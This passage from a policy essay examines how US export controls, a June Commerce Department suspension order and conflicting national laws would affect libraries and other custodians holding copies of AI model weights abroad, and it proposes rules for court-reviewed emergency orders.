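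The order may have exceeded the department's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends prompts to a model and reads its answers hasn't received the technology, because they never see the weights. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but the order restricted foreigners of every nationality. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department withdrew it a week later.

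These arguments would be of little help to custodians, because the same essay says that giving someone access to the weights probably is a release of technology. While the order was in force, Anthropic would probably have needed a licence to send the weights to a British library. An American university might have needed one before letting a foreign employee open its copy. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded the rule creating the control category that would have covered model weights, which is another reason to place copies abroad early.

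Encryption might help somewhat, because American export rules don't treat sending a securely encrypted file abroad as an export in some circumstances. But they can treat handing over the key as a release of the contents. It is unclear whether this applies to one share of a split key, since a single share reveals nothing. A cautious developer would ask the Commerce Department before sending a share.

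American controls can also apply to an item after it leaves the country. If a British custodian passed its copy to a German one, the American government could treat that as a re-export. Prosecuting a national library in London would be difficult, but the library might have an American cloud supplier or American employees whom the government could act against more easily.

In the earlier example of five custodians in four countries, one change kept an American order from stopping more than two of them, so the other three could still approve a release. But an American developer would be unlikely to sign an agreement that let foreign custodians defy an American suspension, because the developer might face penalties for arranging it. A realistic agreement would probably require all five to stop using the model during a suspension. The files would then be safe from any one government, but people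 who wanted to use the model would still have to wait.

Statutory duties could turn this into a direct conflict. The British and Irish legal deposit libraries don't dispose of the material they receive. If Parliament extended that duty to AI models and an American court then ordered a developer to have every copy deleted, the library and the developer couldn't both comply. The EU could create the opposite conflict, because the Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model that the American government allows to stay on sale.

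The simplest rule is for each custodian to obey the courts of its own country, and to act on a foreign order only if a local court recognises it. While orders conflict, the custodians would keep their copies but let nobody use them. This would do no lasting harm in an 18-day suspension like the one in June, but it would be much harder to defend if a hospital were waiting to use a model, or if the suspension had no end date.

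Better rules for emergency orders would help custodians as well as developers. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in law. A custodian could check a public ruling with an end date and show it to the others. The Commerce Department's order was a confidential letter that gave no specific details of its security concern. A custodian that received a similar letter might not be free to tell the others why it had stopped responding.
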